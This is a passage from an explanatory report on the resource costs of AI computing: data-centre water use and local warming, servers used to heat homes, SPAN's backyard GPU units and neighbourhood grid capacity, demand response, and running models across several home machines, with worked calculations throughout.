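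Large companies differ widely in how much water their data centres use per kilowatt-hour. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives 0.12 litres for Amazon in 2025 and 1.15 for Google. Amazon says it cools with air 90 percent of the time. Google has the lower PUE, 1.09 against 1.14, which is consistent with using water to save electricity, although the two companies' climates and buildings also differ. At Google's rate, the median Gemini prompt consumes about a quarter of a millilitre of water, or roughly five drops. Google's total is still large. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's water consumption rose by 34 percent in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, or about 41 billion litres.

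The main difficulty for a town's water supply is demand on the hottest days, which annual totals don't show. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data centre's highest daily water use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. Some planned sites could need up to 8 million gallons (30 million litres) in a day. Data centres also evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other users of public water systems consume about 12 percent and return the rest.

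Cooling without water can increase demand on the electricity grid. Han and colleagues quote a technology company's statement that evaporative cooling at its new Louisiana sites reduces electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, compared with dry cooling. But Zhang and colleagues found that dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature they simulated. Both results can be right because the simulations average over a whole year and include coolant at up to 50 °C, whereas the Louisiana figure applies to the hottest hours, when a dry cooler works worst.

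A home computer evaporates no cooling water, but the power stations that supply it may use some. If it takes several times as much electricity per answer as a data centre, it could still use more water in total.

### Warming around large sites

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, March 2026) reported that land around data centres becomes about 2 °C warmer on average after they open. The study used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 for thousands of sites outside dense cities, and compared each site's temperature with its average over the preceding years. Individual increases ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The warming averaged 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and was detectable up to 10 kilometres away. About 340 million people live within that 10-kilometre range.

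These satellites measure the temperature of the ground and roofs, not of the air that people feel. The method also compares each site only with its own past rather than with similar sites that have no data centre, so it can't separate heat from the servers from the effect of replacing a field with a building.

The distances are the least plausible part. Most of the sites are fairly small, around 10 to 20 megawatts (Judge, 2026, *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*). If a 20-megawatt site spread all its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, it would add 0.06 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 200 from sunlight averaged over day and night.

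Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden jump in temperature around the date a data centre opens. Judge, who works for the data-centre industry's Uptime Institute, suggests that roofs and car parks could account for the warming, but these are in place well before opening. Heat from the servers doesn't fit a sudden jump either, because operators usually fill the building with them gradually.

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study that used comparison sites and 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo. Daytime ground temperatures fell by 1.8 to 2.2 °C after the sites opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. At night, when the servers' heat should be easiest to detect, warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. Regional warming on the scale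 of the earlier claim would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release. The study's lead author works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the result, but the energy calculation is easy to check and supports the same conclusion as the one above.

Large data centres measurably warm the air close to them. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study of four data centres in the Phoenix area, ranging from 36 to 169 megawatts. Between June and October 2025, researchers drove cars with air-temperature sensors upwind and downwind of the sites. The air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter.

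This is compatible with the Tokyo study, which also allows for up to 1 °C of air warming within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates. The heat from a 169-megawatt site at full power, spread over a circle with a 500-metre radius, would be about 215 watts per square metre, similar to average sunlight. Most of this heat rises or blows away, but some of it could warm the next few streets.

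There is less evidence about heat from clusters of data centres in towns. Residents of Slough, near London, complained of hot spots during a heatwave in June 2026. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported that researchers thought the residents were probably feeling heat from the data centres. Measurements like those in Phoenix would help to distinguish that heat from the ordinary warmth of a built-up area.

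Moving the same computing into homes would remove these concentrated plumes of hot air and release the heat indoors, where it is useful in winter but unwanted in summer.

### One kilowatt-hour in a home

Suppose a home computer uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity and releases the same amount of heat into a room. The effect on the household's total energy use depends on what the heating or cooling system would otherwise have done.

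If the room has an ordinary electric heater with a thermostat, the heater uses one kilowatt-hour less, so the computing adds nothing to the electricity bill. With a gas boiler that turns 90 percent of its fuel's energy into useful heat, the household saves about 1.1 kilowatt-hours of gas (1 ÷ 0.9).

A heat pump moves heat from outdoors into the house, so it delivers more heat than the electricity it uses. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is the number of units of heat it delivers per unit of electricity. At a COP of 3, it uses 0.33 kilowatt-hours of electricity to deliver one kilowatt-hour of heat, so each kilowatt-hour of heat from the computer saves only 0.33 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In summer, an air conditioner with the same COP uses an extra 0.33 kilowatt-hours to remove that much heat.

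| What happens to the heat from 1 kWh of computing | Change in heating or cooling | Net energy use |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces heat from an electric heater | 1 kWh less electricity | None |
| It replaces heat from a gas boiler | 1.1 kWh less gas | 1 kWh more electricity, 1.1 kWh less gas |
| It replaces heat from a heat pump | 0.33 kWh less electricity | 0.67 kWh more electricity |
| Nobody needs it, and there is no air conditioning | None | 1 kWh more electricity |
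| An air conditioner removes it | 0.33 kWh more electricity | 1.33 kWh more electricity |
| A data centre removes it | 0.09 to 0.56 kWh for cooling and other overhead | 1.09 to 1.56 kWh more electricity |

The last row uses Google's PUE of 1.09 and the survey average of 1.56. Home computing does better than Google's figure when the house needs heat and worse when an air conditioner is running.

For the gas boiler, the result depends on how the local grid generates electricity. Burning 1.1 kilowatt-hours of gas emits about 200 grams of carbon dioxide. At the world average of about 480 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity, each kilowatt-hour of computing still adds about 280 grams after subtracting the emissions from the gas saved. On a grid that emits less than about 200 grams per kilowatt-hour, the gas saved would have emitted more than the computer's electricity does.

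Most homes need heat for only part of the year. If a house with a heat pump needs heating for six months and air conditioning for three, and the computer is equally busy all year, the average net energy use per kilowatt-hour the computer draws is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.92 kilowatt-hours. With electric heaters instead, it is about 0.58. A server doing the same work would therefore use somewhat less net energy in this house than in one of Google's data centres.

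By the earlier estimates, an ordinary home computer uses roughly 10 to 16 times as much electricity per answer as a busy data centre, even counting the data centre's overhead. In winter, in a house with a heat pump, the computer's heat offsets about a third of that electricity, which still leaves a factor of 7 to 11. The heat fully compensates for the computer's inefficiency only where it replaces an ordinary electric heater, and a household with such a heater could save far more by installing a heat pump.

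Even these savings assume that the heat arrives when and where someone wants it. A computer in a spare room may overheat that room while the boiler keeps heating the rest of the house. Casual use also produces little heat. Twenty answers a day at 2 watt-hours each produce as much as a 1,500-watt heater does in about a minute and a half.

### Servers as heaters

Several companies have tried to make the heat a product. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Virginia proposed the "data furnace", a cabinet of servers that would replace a home's main heating system. They pointed out that servers blow out air at about 40 to 50 °C, too cool to generate electricity efficiently but suitable for heating a house. The cloud company would get space and cooling without having to put up a building.

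The French company Qarnot sold a smaller version of the idea, an electric radiator with computer processors in place of a heating element. Customers sent Qarnot computing jobs, such as rendering animation, and the processors warmed the room as they ran. Qarnot later moved towards larger computing boilers for whole buildings. The radiators have a problem in summer, when customers may still want computing but the rooms don't need heating.

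#### heata

Heata avoids most of this problem by heating water, which households need all year. The company attaches a server to a home's hot-water cylinder and pays for the electricity the server uses. According to Centrica, the parent company of British Gas, each unit can provide up to 4 kilowatt-hours of hot water a day. Centrica expects savings of up to £340 a year for a home that heats its water with electricity and £120 for one that uses gas. British Gas planned a three-month trial in the homes of ten employees.

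The savings are estimates that seem to assume the household uses the full 4 kilowatt-hours every day. That comes to 1,460 kilowatt-hours a year, so a saving of £340 works out at 23 pence per kilowatt-hour, close to an ordinary British electricity price. A household that uses less hot water or goes on holiday would save less.

The limit of 4 kilowatt-hours a day also restricts the computing, because it allows an average power of only 167 watts. A single H100 accelerator at its full 700 watts would produce 16.8 kilowatt-hours of heat a day, about four times as much as a heata unit puts into the cylinder. The heata units suit general cloud jobs that can run in the background. A large language model would need several accelerators and somewhere that could use much more heat.

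#### HeatHub and the SHIELD trial

A HeatHub, made by the British company Thermify, heats a whole home. Data Centre Review's *UK Power Networks’ SHIELD turns edge data centres into home heating systems* describes it as a unit about the size of a large heat pump, with around 500 Raspberry Pi modules in a bath of oil. The oil carries their heat to the radiators and hot water. The modules process cloud jobs for paying customers over a separate internet connection.

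*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) gives the maximum power draw of a Raspberry Pi 5 as 15 watts, so the 500 in a HeatHub could produce up to 7.5 kilowatts of heat. That is plenty for a small house, but a HeatHub is poorly suited to large AI models because its memory is split among hundreds of small, slow computers, which would have to exchange messages over a network for every token. It is better suited to work that divides into many small, independent jobs.

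UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity grid in London and the east and south-east of England, is testing the units in a project called SHIELD. It plans to include up to 300 social tenants over four years. All of them get solar panels and a battery, and about a third also get a HeatHub. Low-income tenants pay £5.60 a month for the heat, however much they use.

Most published savings are modelled estimates. UK Power Networks' *SHIELD* gives expected cuts of 20 to 40 percent in household energy costs and more than 90 percent in carbon emissions. There is much less measured data so far. Monitoring of the pilot installation suggests households could cut electricity costs by around 20 percent. The unit reliably reached the temperatures residents asked for, but the pilot showed a need for better leak protection, resilience in power cuts and heating controls.

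News reports have focused on a more dramatic figure. Homebuilding & Renovating's *Sheds turned into energy rooms* reports that a couple in a two-bedroom bungalow in Essex saw their monthly energy bill fall from about £375 to between £40 and £60. This is one household, the first to replace its gas boiler with a HeatHub. It also received solar panels and batteries, and the article doesn't separate their effects from the HeatHub's. The couple's bill excludes the HeatHub's electricity, which Thermify's computing customers pay for.

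The expected cut in carbon emissions depends on a similar accounting choice. The Energy Networks Association, the trade body for Britain's network companies, states in its project summary that the calculation treats the HeatHub's heat as emissions-free because it is a by-product of computing. That is reasonable only if the computing customers count all the emissions from the electricity. If they also claim a reduction because their computers heat homes, the same saving is counted twice.

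The association also says that a HeatHub's carbon emissions are 70 percent lower than a large data centre's, because it needs less electricity. Avoiding the data centre's cooling can't explain the whole reduction, since eliminating all the overhead would save only 36 percent of the electricity even at a PUE of 1.56. The rest would have to come from more efficient computers or from counting the heat as a saving, and the summary doesn't say which.

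Whether a HeatHub saves energy depends mainly on whether someone wants the computing. If a customer's job would otherwise run in a data centre, the home gets its heat for almost no additional electricity. If Thermify had to run unnecessary jobs on a cold night to keep a house warm, the HeatHub would be an expensive electric heater, using about three times as much electricity as a heat pump. UK Power Networks hopes to deliver more than 100,000 SHIELD systems a year by 2030. If all of them included a HeatHub, they would need 50 million Raspberry Pi modules a year, and enough computing customers to keep those modules busy through the winter.

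SPAN's home servers release their heat outdoors, so they don't help heat the home or add to its air conditioning costs.

### Heating a town from a data centre

A large data centre can also supply heat to homes if it is near a district heating network, which pumps hot water from a central plant through underground pipes to many buildings. The computers stay in one place, where operators can maintain them and serve many users at once.

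Liquid cooling makes heat easier to move because hot water is simpler to pipe than warm air. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (Suarez, Bockelmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that fully liquid-cooled supercomputers transfer more than 95 percent of their heat to water. Air-cooled machines converted by adding cooling plates typically transfer only about 70 percent.

The water leaving a data centre is often too cool for heating networks to use directly. German centres typically send coolant to their computers at 30 to 40 °C, and in the best systems it comes back at least 10 °C warmer. Many older heating networks need water at 70 °C or more. A heat pump can raise the temperature, but it uses electricity.

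Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede worked through a hypothetical case at Umeå University in northern Sweden. A heat pump would use 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity to turn each kilowatt-hour of heat from the computers into 1.5 kilowatt-hours of useful heat for the campus. They estimate that this would raise the facility's PUE from 1.03 to 1.33. The computing centre would look much less efficient by that measure alone, even though the campus would need less heat from elsewhere.

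A heat pump that drew on outdoor air at a COP of 3 would also use 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity to deliver 1.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. The computers' heat has the advantage of being much warmer than Swedish winter air, which would probably lower an outdoor heat pump's COP. The climate benefit may be modest in Umeå, where district heat comes mainly from burning waste and wood and causes only 65 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour.

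LUMI, a scientific supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, supplies waste heat to the town's heating network, using heat pumps to raise its temperature. Its operators expected it to provide about a fifth of the area's district heat. LUMI draws about 7.1 megawatts, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, and runs on low-carbon electricity. Kajaani suits this because it has long, cold winters, an existing network and a supercomputer small enough for the town to use its heat.

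It would be hard to find enough buildings for a much larger data centre to heat. At full power, a 100-megawatt site releases 876 million kilowatt-hours of heat a year, enough for 73,000 homes if each needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours. Those homes would all have to be connected to the same network. The data centre produces heat all year, but homes need most of their heat in winter, and Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede's campus needs it for only about six months. Without large-scale storage, the operator still has to build enough ordinary cooling for the summer.

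Developers often choose sites for their land and grid connections, and these sites may be far from any town. Imperial College London concludes that practical barriers have so far prevented widespread reuse of data-centre heat. Germany has tried to change this by law. According to Suarez and colleagues (2024), data centres that open from July 2026 must reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, rising to 20 percent for those that open from July 2028. Even at 20 percent, most of the heat could still go into the air.

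## Home servers and the electricity grid

A home server gets its electricity through the grid. In the United States, high-voltage transmission lines carry power from power stations to substations, where large transformers lower the voltage. A medium-voltage line called a feeder carries the power through a district, usually to several hundred or a few thousand customers. A smaller transformer, on a pole or in a metal box at the kerb, lowers the voltage again for perhaps five to fifteen houses. Inside each house, an electrical panel divides the power among circuits and cuts off any circuit that draws too much.

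Every piece of this equipment can carry only so much current, which engineers measure in amps:

power (watts) = voltage (volts) × current (amps)

A typical newer American house has a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, so its panel can accept up to 48 kilowatts. A feeder often carries 5 to 10 megawatts.

A 100-megawatt data centre needs as much power as ten or more feeders can carry, so the utility usually has to connect it to the transmission network through a new or enlarged substation. Engineers first study whether the existing lines can carry the load. The utility then needs permits and large transformers that manufacturers build to order, so a connection can take four to seven years.

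New power supply is also slow to arrive. Power stations and batteries totalling more than 2,060 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid in late 2025, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count cited by Scientific American. Developers will probably never build many of these projects.

### SPAN's XFRA unit

SPAN uses existing grid connections. Its XFRA unit, developed with Nvidia, is about the size of an air conditioner and stands outside a house. According to ESS News' *Span and Nvidia to develop backyard AI data centers with batteries*, it contains 16 Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, four ordinary processors and three terabytes of memory. A liquid loop and a heat pump cool the chips without consuming water. SPAN also installs a battery and one of its smart electrical panels, which measures and controls each circuit in the house.

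At full power a unit draws about 12.5 kilowatts. Three sums show what that means:

- 8,000 units × 12.5 kilowatts = 100 megawatts
- 12.5 kilowatts × 72 hours = 900 kilowatt-hours
- 80 amps × 240 volts = 19.2 kilowatts

Each unit draws about 12.5 kilowatts, so 8,000 units match a 100-megawatt data centre. An average US household draws 1.25 kilowatts, about a tenth as much as one unit.

SPAN wants to use the spare capacity in homes' electrical connections. Chris Lander, XFRA's vice president, told Scientific American that homes with 200-amp connections typically peak at about 80 amps. Setting aside another 40 as a buffer leaves 80, which Lander says are never used. The unit needs 52 amps at full power, so it fits within the house's own connection.

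### Is the spare capacity free?

The distribution network can't deliver 200 amps to every house at once. Utilities size shared equipment on the assumption that households draw the most power at different times, such as when one family runs its oven while another is out. Engineers call this load diversity. It lets ten houses share a transformer that could supply only one of them at its panel's full rating.

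Average network load doesn't show how much capacity is left at the busiest hour. Rao and Lander's *XFRA™ White Paper* puts the average load on residential electrical infrastructure at about 40 percent of its peak capacity. Arch Rao, SPAN's chief executive, gave a similar figure of 40 to 45 percent for the distribution network in Latitude Media's *Span to launch mini AI data centers for distributed at-home compute*. But a feeder that averages 40 percent may reach 90 percent on a hot evening, when a computer that runs constantly still draws its full 12.5 kilowatts.

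Rich Brown, who researched energy technologies at Berkeley Lab for more than 30 years, objected that planners rely on diversity in electricity demand to average out peaks and valleys. He told Scientific American that home data centres would fill the valleys and might create new peaks.

Suppose a transformer can supply 50 kilowatts and serves ten houses. Together they draw 40 kilowatts for four hours on a hot evening and 10 kilowatts overnight. SPAN has not specified its battery, so this example uses 13.5 kilowatt-hours, a common size for a home battery. All these numbers are illustrative.

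| XFRA units on the street | Evening load (kW) | Overnight load (kW) | Energy needed above the limit over four hours (kWh) | Energy in the units' batteries (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 65 | 35 | 60 | 27 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 160 | 54 |
| 10 | 165 | 135 | 460 | 135 |

One unit takes the street slightly over the limit in the evening, and its battery can cover the difference. With two units, the batteries run out before the peak ends. Without batteries, those two units would have to slow to 40 percent of full power throughout the four-hour peak. Four units take the street over the limit even at night, so they would have to slow down just to recharge their batteries.

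Utilities often let a transformer run above its rated load for a few hours because it can cool afterwards. Two XFRA units would raise the overnight load from 10 kilowatts to 35, so the transformer would start the next day warmer, and heat ages its insulation.

Meanwhile, every house in the example could remain well below its own 200-amp limit. A panel that monitors only one house therefore can't protect the transformer. Someone has to add up the demand of all ten houses, either with a meter on the transformer or with readings from every home. SPAN could do this in a new development where the builder has installed its panels in every house. The utility could also install a larger transformer from the start, but then the units would be using new capacity rather than spare capacity.

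The same problem exists higher up the network. If 1,500 homes share an 8-megawatt feeder and one in ten has an XFRA unit, the units can draw 1.9 megawatts, almost a quarter of the feeder's capacity. Spreading 8,000 units across many districts may avoid a new substation, but power stations still have to generate the same 100 megawatts.

#### Electric cars and heating

Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied data-centre energy use, warned in Scientific American that today's spare electrical capacity may not last. Households are switching to electric cars, heating and water heating, and adding solar panels, and planners would have to account for these changes.

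A home car charger commonly draws 7 to 11 kilowatts, nearly as much as an XFRA unit, but only for a few hours. In the example, two cars charging overnight at 10 kilowatts each would raise the load to 30 kilowatts, which the transformer can easily supply. Two XFRA units on the same street would raise the total to 55 kilowatts, using overnight capacity that the cars could have used.

Solar power could make a constant load more useful at midday, when panels in some neighbourhoods produce more electricity than the homes consume. But rooftop panels wouldn't supply much of what a unit needs. A 7-kilowatt system in a sunny place produces about 35 kilowatt-hours a day, and an XFRA unit can use 300.

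### What SPAN would do at the peak

Lander told Scientific American that SPAN can reduce demand by using the battery, slowing work that isn't urgent or transferring jobs to units elsewhere. According to Rao and Lander, when a household's demand peaks, the system first draws on the battery, then in extreme cases reduces flexible loads such as car charging. It interrupts the server only during an outage, a safety shutdown or a request from the utility to cut demand.

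Under this arrangement, a family's car might charge more slowly while the server keeps running at full power. Many people wouldn't notice if the car was still ready by morning, but this falls slightly short of Lander's assurance that the household's experience would be "untouched".

There is some evidence that home batteries can help a local network. The solar company Sunrun (2026) reported in February that more than 1,000 homes with solar panels and batteries had exported power to relieve overloaded parts of the grid, in a programme with the Californian utility PG&E that aimed to avoid or delay upgrades. But those batteries didn't also have to power a 12.5-kilowatt computer. At full power, an XFRA unit would empty the example's 13.5-kilowatt-hour battery in about 65 minutes.

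Moving work elsewhere helps only if other machines have spare capacity. A heatwave can strain the grid across a whole region, so SPAN would need spare units in places with milder weather, or customers who could wait. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is convinced that the system is technically feasible, but told Scientific American that moving work and making repairs may cost more than SPAN expects.

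The conflict is partly commercial. Rao and Lander present the units both as dependable, always-on computers and as loads that SPAN can cut when the grid is under stress. These promises are compatible if cuts are rare, but if a street needs cuts every summer evening, SPAN's expensive chips earn less money.

### Who pays

SPAN owns the servers and batteries and installs them for free. Latitude Media reports that the household pays a flat $150 a month for both electricity and internet. An average household's own use of 900 kilowatt-hours a month would cost $153 at about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the offer roughly amounts to free internet. Ryan Harris, SPAN's chief revenue officer, told ESS News that both services could be free in places where the units are most valuable. During a power cut, the household can use any charge left in the battery.

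The server's electricity costs far more than the household's. At full power, the server uses 9,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $1,530 at the same rate. SPAN would cover this with revenue from selling computing to cloud and AI companies. It expects to use ordinary residential tariffs, although Harris said that some utilities had asked about creating new ones.

Industrial customers in the US typically pay about 8 cents less per kilowatt-hour than households. For 100 megawatts running all year, the difference is about $70 million. Rao nevertheless expects XFRA to be much cheaper to build, at $3 million per megawatt compared with at least $15 million for a conventional data centre. For 100 megawatts, the saving would be $1.2 billion, enough to cover 17 years of the higher electricity price.

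The $3 million figure can't include the computers, because it works out at $37,500 per unit and 16 GPUs of this kind cost well over $100,000. ESS News describes a calculation by Abe Yokell, an investor in SPAN, that uses an Nvidia estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt for a complete data centre. On that basis, saving $12 million per megawatt would reduce the total cost by about a quarter rather than four-fifths. The share could be larger with XFRA's chips, which are cheaper than those in the most powerful AI data centres. Koomey asks whether such benefits outweigh a large site's economies of scale.

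#### Neighbours' bills

SPAN argues that its units could lower everyone's electricity rates by spreading the cost of the network over more sales:

network charge per kilowatt-hour = annual network cost ÷ kilowatt-hours sold

The ten houses in the example use about 108,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and one XFRA unit at full power would roughly double that. If their share of the network's cost is $6,000 a year, the network charge would fall from 5.6 to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Harris expects a continuous load of 7 to 12 kilowatts, which would reduce the charge somewhat less.

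Replacing the transformer wouldn't necessarily cancel this benefit. A new one, at an illustrative cost of $15,000 spread over 30 years, would add $500 a year before interest, and the network charge would still be only 3.0 cents. Upgrades to feeders and substations could cost much more. Extra demand can also raise the price of the electricity itself, which the formula doesn't include.

Whether the neighbours help pay for a new transformer depends on whether the utility adds it to its general costs or charges the company that needs the capacity. Utilities often require a large data centre to pay for much of its own connection, but a server behind an ordinary household meter might not trigger the same rules. Even if SPAN paid $15,000 for a new transformer with every unit, 8,000 transformers would cost $120 million, a tenth of the construction saving that Rao claims. Waiting for the transformers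 could be a bigger problem, because SPAN's main selling point is speed, and Rao expects to install 8,000 units in about six months.

### The home trials in late 2026

Rogelberg reports that SPAN has run prototypes for paying customers, including some in Northern California. Its next step is a trial in 100 homes in the south-western US, probably Nevada or Arizona, with 1,600 GPUs and about 1.25 megawatts of demand in total. According to its white paper, SPAN planned to hold the trial early in the third quarter of 2026, but Scientific American later gave the date as autumn. By early December, there seemed to be no published results and no public report that all 100 units were running.

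The housebuilder PulteGroup is also testing the units to see "if the technology proves out", according to Bisnow's *Nvidia, PulteGroup Partner With Startup To Test Data Centers Attached To New Homes*. Corbit (2026) reports in *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities* that SPAN and Sunrun expanded a partnership in September to combine solar panels, batteries and AI computing in newly built communities.

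SPAN plans to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027. That means at least 80,000 units a year, or roughly one for every twelve new single-family homes in the US. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, made a preliminary estimate that 30 to 40 percent of homes might be suitable for a small data centre, so finding enough houses shouldn't be the main obstacle at first. Manufacturing and maintaining the units, and powering them from the local grid, would be much harder when going from 100 units to 80,000 a year.

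Sunrun expanded a separate pilot in July 2026. According to Utility Dive, the pilot puts machines about the size of a small desktop computer in homes that already have Sunrun's solar panels and batteries. Sunrun sells the computing to businesses and pays the households. It plans to schedule the work around each home's electricity use and rates. Sunrun hasn't disclosed the pilot's size or budget. It expected to finish over the following months, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

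Sunrun's chief executive, Mary Powell, said hosts might earn several hundred dollars a month, according to TMTPost's *美国光伏巨头进军“卖算力”赛道*. This is a possibility rather than a published rate, and the payment would have to come out of what a fairly small computer can earn. The effect on the grid should be much easier to manage than XFRA's. A machine drawing 500 watts would use 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which a home's solar panels and battery could often supply.

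### A data centre that reduces its demand

A large data centre could also make better use of the existing grid by drawing less power at busy times. In December 2025, National Grid, the software company Emerald AI and several partners tested this on 96 Nvidia GPUs in London. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that they sent the site more than 200 simulated grid events over five days. Emerald AI's software adjusted the cluster's power to the requested level each time, cutting it by up to 40 percent.

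In one test, the cluster cut its power use by 30 percent in about 30 seconds. In other tests, it reduced demand on request for up to 10 hours, or responded to the surge in electricity use when British television viewers make tea at half-time in a football match. Critical work continued as normal, so the cuts had to come from work that could be slowed or delayed. A service that handles only urgent requests would have less to cut.

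The trial was small, and the grid events were simulated. The 96 GPUs probably drew between 100 and 200 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen XFRA units. National Grid also has a financial interest because its investment arm backs Emerald AI. The partners plan to use the same approach at Aurora, a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia.

If a 100-megawatt site could reliably cut its use by 40 percent, the grid would have to supply only 60 megawatts at the busiest hour. The site would still need a local connection that could carry 100 megawatts, but the utility might be able to connect it before strengthening the wider network. National Grid hopes the results will influence rules that give flexible sites faster connections. The UK is expected to have more than 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, and National Grid estimates that they could free more than 2 gigawatts when needed. That would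 require a large majority of them to take part.

The utility can check such a promise at one meter. With home servers, it would have to trust or monitor thousands of sites. However, a fleet of home units can reduce demand on a particular street. A medium-sized site might be a better compromise. Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested that a 20-megawatt data centre could offer the grid similar benefits to those of home servers. It would replace 1,600 XFRA units and keep the chips in a guarded building rather than in people's gardens.

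### Ordinary laptops and desktops

Running a model on a personal computer has little effect on the local grid. The MacBook in the earlier tests drew at most 43 watts, so about 290 of them would draw as much as one XFRA unit. A Mac Studio draws 200 watts, and 60 of them would draw slightly less than one unit.

Most owners also use their computers intermittently and at different times, so load diversity still applies. Even if all ten households in the transformer example ran a 700-watt gaming PC throughout the hottest evening, the street's demand would rise from 40 to 47 kilowatts, which the transformer could supply.

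## Pooling devices and surviving failures

A household or office with several computers can pool them in two ways. It can keep a complete copy of a model on each machine and send each request to whichever machine is free, or it can split one model across the machines so that they all work on every token. Keeping complete copies is simple and copes well with failures, but each machine needs enough memory for the whole model. Splitting can run a model too large for any one machine, but the network delays every token, and losing one machine can stop the whole group.

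### Sending whole requests to free machines

Nvidia's Personal AI Router (PAIR), an open-source program in beta testing, sends each request whole to a single machine. It works with Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home. An agent sends its request to the usual local address, where PAIR intercepts it. PAIR looks for a paired machine that is awake, has the requested model and isn't busy with something else, such as a game. That machine generates the answer, and PAIR passes it back to the agent.

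Pooling devices helps when there are several requests at once. In Nvidia's demonstration, an agent divided the sorting of a household's inbox among five subagents, which all used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. One laptop took 18 minutes on average. A laptop, a DGX Spark and a PC with an RTX 5090 working together took 8 minutes and 48 seconds.

Three machines were therefore about twice as fast as one, but Nvidia doesn't give a time for the RTX 5090 alone. That card reads its memory more than six times as fast as the DGX Spark, so it alone might have been much faster than the laptop. Nvidia describes the test as unofficial and specific to this set-up. The extra machines would not have sped up a single long question, except perhaps by giving it a faster machine to run on.

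### Splitting one model across several machines

The usual way to split a model over a slow network is to give each machine a block of consecutive layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. It works as follows:

1. The software assigns the layers in order. With 80 layers and four machines, each machine might load 20.
2. The user's computer converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to the machine with the first layers.
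3. That machine runs its layers, stores its own part of the key-value cache and sends a new list of numbers to the next machine.
4. The last machine sends its result back, and the user's computer picks the next token. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for every token.

Each message from one machine to the next is a hop, so

time per token = sum of the machines' computing times + number of hops × network delay

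Splitting a model this way doesn't make the computing faster, because the machines take turns. With four machines and one user, each is busy at most a quarter of the time.

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 40 GB, and reading its weights accounts for all the computing time. The user's own computer holds the first layers, so four machines need four hops. The delays in the table are illustrative: 1 millisecond per hop for a wired home network, 5 for Wi-Fi and 50 for machines on different continents.

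| Machines | Computing time per token | Wired home network | Wi-Fi | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 computers that read 250 GB/s | 160 ms | 6.1 tokens/s | 5.6 tokens/s | 2.8 tokens/s |
| 10 computers that read 250 GB/s | 160 ms | 5.9 tokens/s | 4.8 tokens/s | 1.5 tokens/s |
| 4 PCs with an RTX 5090 | 22 ms | 38 tokens/s | 24 tokens/s | 4.5 tokens/s |

Home Wi-Fi slows a group of slow computers very little. Over the internet, even the four fast PCs spend 90 percent of their time waiting for messages, so better graphics cards would hardly help.

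The messages between machines are small during decode. For a model with 175 billion parameters, one token's list of numbers takes up about 24 kilobytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can send in 2 milliseconds. During prefill, the machines have to pass on the numbers for the whole prompt. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, that is about 49 megabytes, which takes 4 seconds per hop at the same speed.

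### Petals

Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known system to run a very large language model on volunteers' computers. It ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM would have needed 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each. Storing the weights at 8 bits halved the number of cards, which also halved the number of hops between machines.

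In a real test, 14 servers in Europe and North America produced 0.83 tokens per second, so a 400-token answer would have taken about eight minutes. That was still more than four times as fast as the best calculated speed for a single data-centre GPU fetching the weights from ordinary memory for every token.

The follow-up study, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), provides a check on the formula. It ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three servers and varied the simulated network between them. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 megabits per second to 100 made no difference to the speed on short sequences. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 2.29 tokens per second to 1.57, adding 0.2 seconds per token. This matches the four hops a message makes from the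 user through three servers and back, at 50 milliseconds each.

The formula underestimated the added delay for a longer chain. With BLOOM on 12 simulated servers, the same change added about 0.95 seconds per token, compared with the 0.65 seconds the formula gives for 13 hops.

Several people can use a chain of servers more efficiently than one person can, because the servers can work for one user while another user's message is travelling. When eight people used the 12 servers at once, each got output about 20 percent more slowly than a single user would have, so the total output was more than six times as high.

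### Home Wi-Fi and the internet since 2025

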